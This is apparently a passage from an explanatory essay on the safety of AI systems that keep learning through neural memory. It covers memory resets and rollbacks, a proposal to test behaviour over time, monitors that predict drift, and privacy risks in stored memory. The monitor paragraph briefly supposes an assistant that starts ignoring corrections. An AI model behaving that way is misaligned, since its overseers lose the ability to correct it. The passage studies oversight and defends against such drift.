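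The Oxford Martin piece also suggests keeping safety behavior in stable parts of the network and letting only other parts learn. Tandon and colleagues' design is similar in that it pairs each changing layer with a frozen one. But the language and persona instructions in Afendulev and colleagues' hybrids depended on the changing part, so this separation may not arise unless the model is trained for it. *HiPPO Zoo* (2026) instead explores giving state-space models explicit memory mechanisms whose contents are easier to interpret.

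Developers can reset the memory on a schedule without interpreting what it contains. Frequent resets limit how long a bad write can last, but they also make the assistant forget the project it's working on. If developers save the memory regularly, they can instead return to the last copy that passed its tests and lose only what came afterwards. They would also have to withhold the text that caused the problem from the model.

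### Testing a path instead of a snapshot

Safety tests usually examine one fixed version of a model before release. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that for a system that keeps learning, evaluators should study the paths its behavior can take. They propose running many copies of the system through long series of interactions in a controlled environment. Some copies would follow scripts, some would talk to simulated users who react to them, and some would choose their own next steps. At regular intervals, evaluators would pause learning and test each copy's abilities and tendencies.

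Pausing matters because tests may change a model that learns from them. Neural memory makes pausing fairly easy, since evaluators can copy the memory, run the tests on the copy and then delete it, leaving the original unaffected.

Pacchiardi and colleagues would then use these recorded paths to train monitors that predict how a deployed system will change. A monitor would use the current state and the likely next inputs to estimate, for example, the chance that the assistant will start ignoring corrections. It should also warn developers when its predictions become unreliable, so that they can pause learning or restore an earlier state.

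This plan could fail because changing systems can be sensitive to small differences and can have several stable end states, some of which the tests may never reach. For example, an assistant's brief answers might reinforce its habit of brevity. If its memory starts just above the level that triggers brief answers, the habit can grow and persist, but if it starts just below, the habit fades. If every test started below that level, evaluators would never see the brief assistant. Even many good runs therefore can't prove that there is no bad end state, although a single run that reaches one is enough to show that it exists.

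Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want developers to choose update rules that are easier to predict. They also suggest stopping a system from accumulating more experience once predictions are no longer reliable. Under the drift-bounded rule above, two different memories that receive identical writes grow closer with every token. This guarantee weakens when the memory affects the writes, as it does when an assistant learns from its own answers. Their paper is a proposal, and nobody seems to have tried the full method on a neural memory.

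Evaluators need to test only what can happen within one conversation if a model's memory resets after each one. Without resets, every user may end up with a different system. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, points out that an audit before release would reveal little about what such a model could later do in a particular company or laboratory. Regulators might want to monitor individual copies, which he warns could raise serious privacy concerns.

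Recordings of a neural memory would raise the same concerns even without the conversation text. Fu and colleagues used a small sample of the memory to estimate the ages of synthetic authors, with an average error of 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age. They recommend protecting a saved memory as carefully as the prompt that produced it, and clearing or recomputing it between sessions. But an investigator trying to find out when a disposition first appeared would want developers to keep these recordings much longer.
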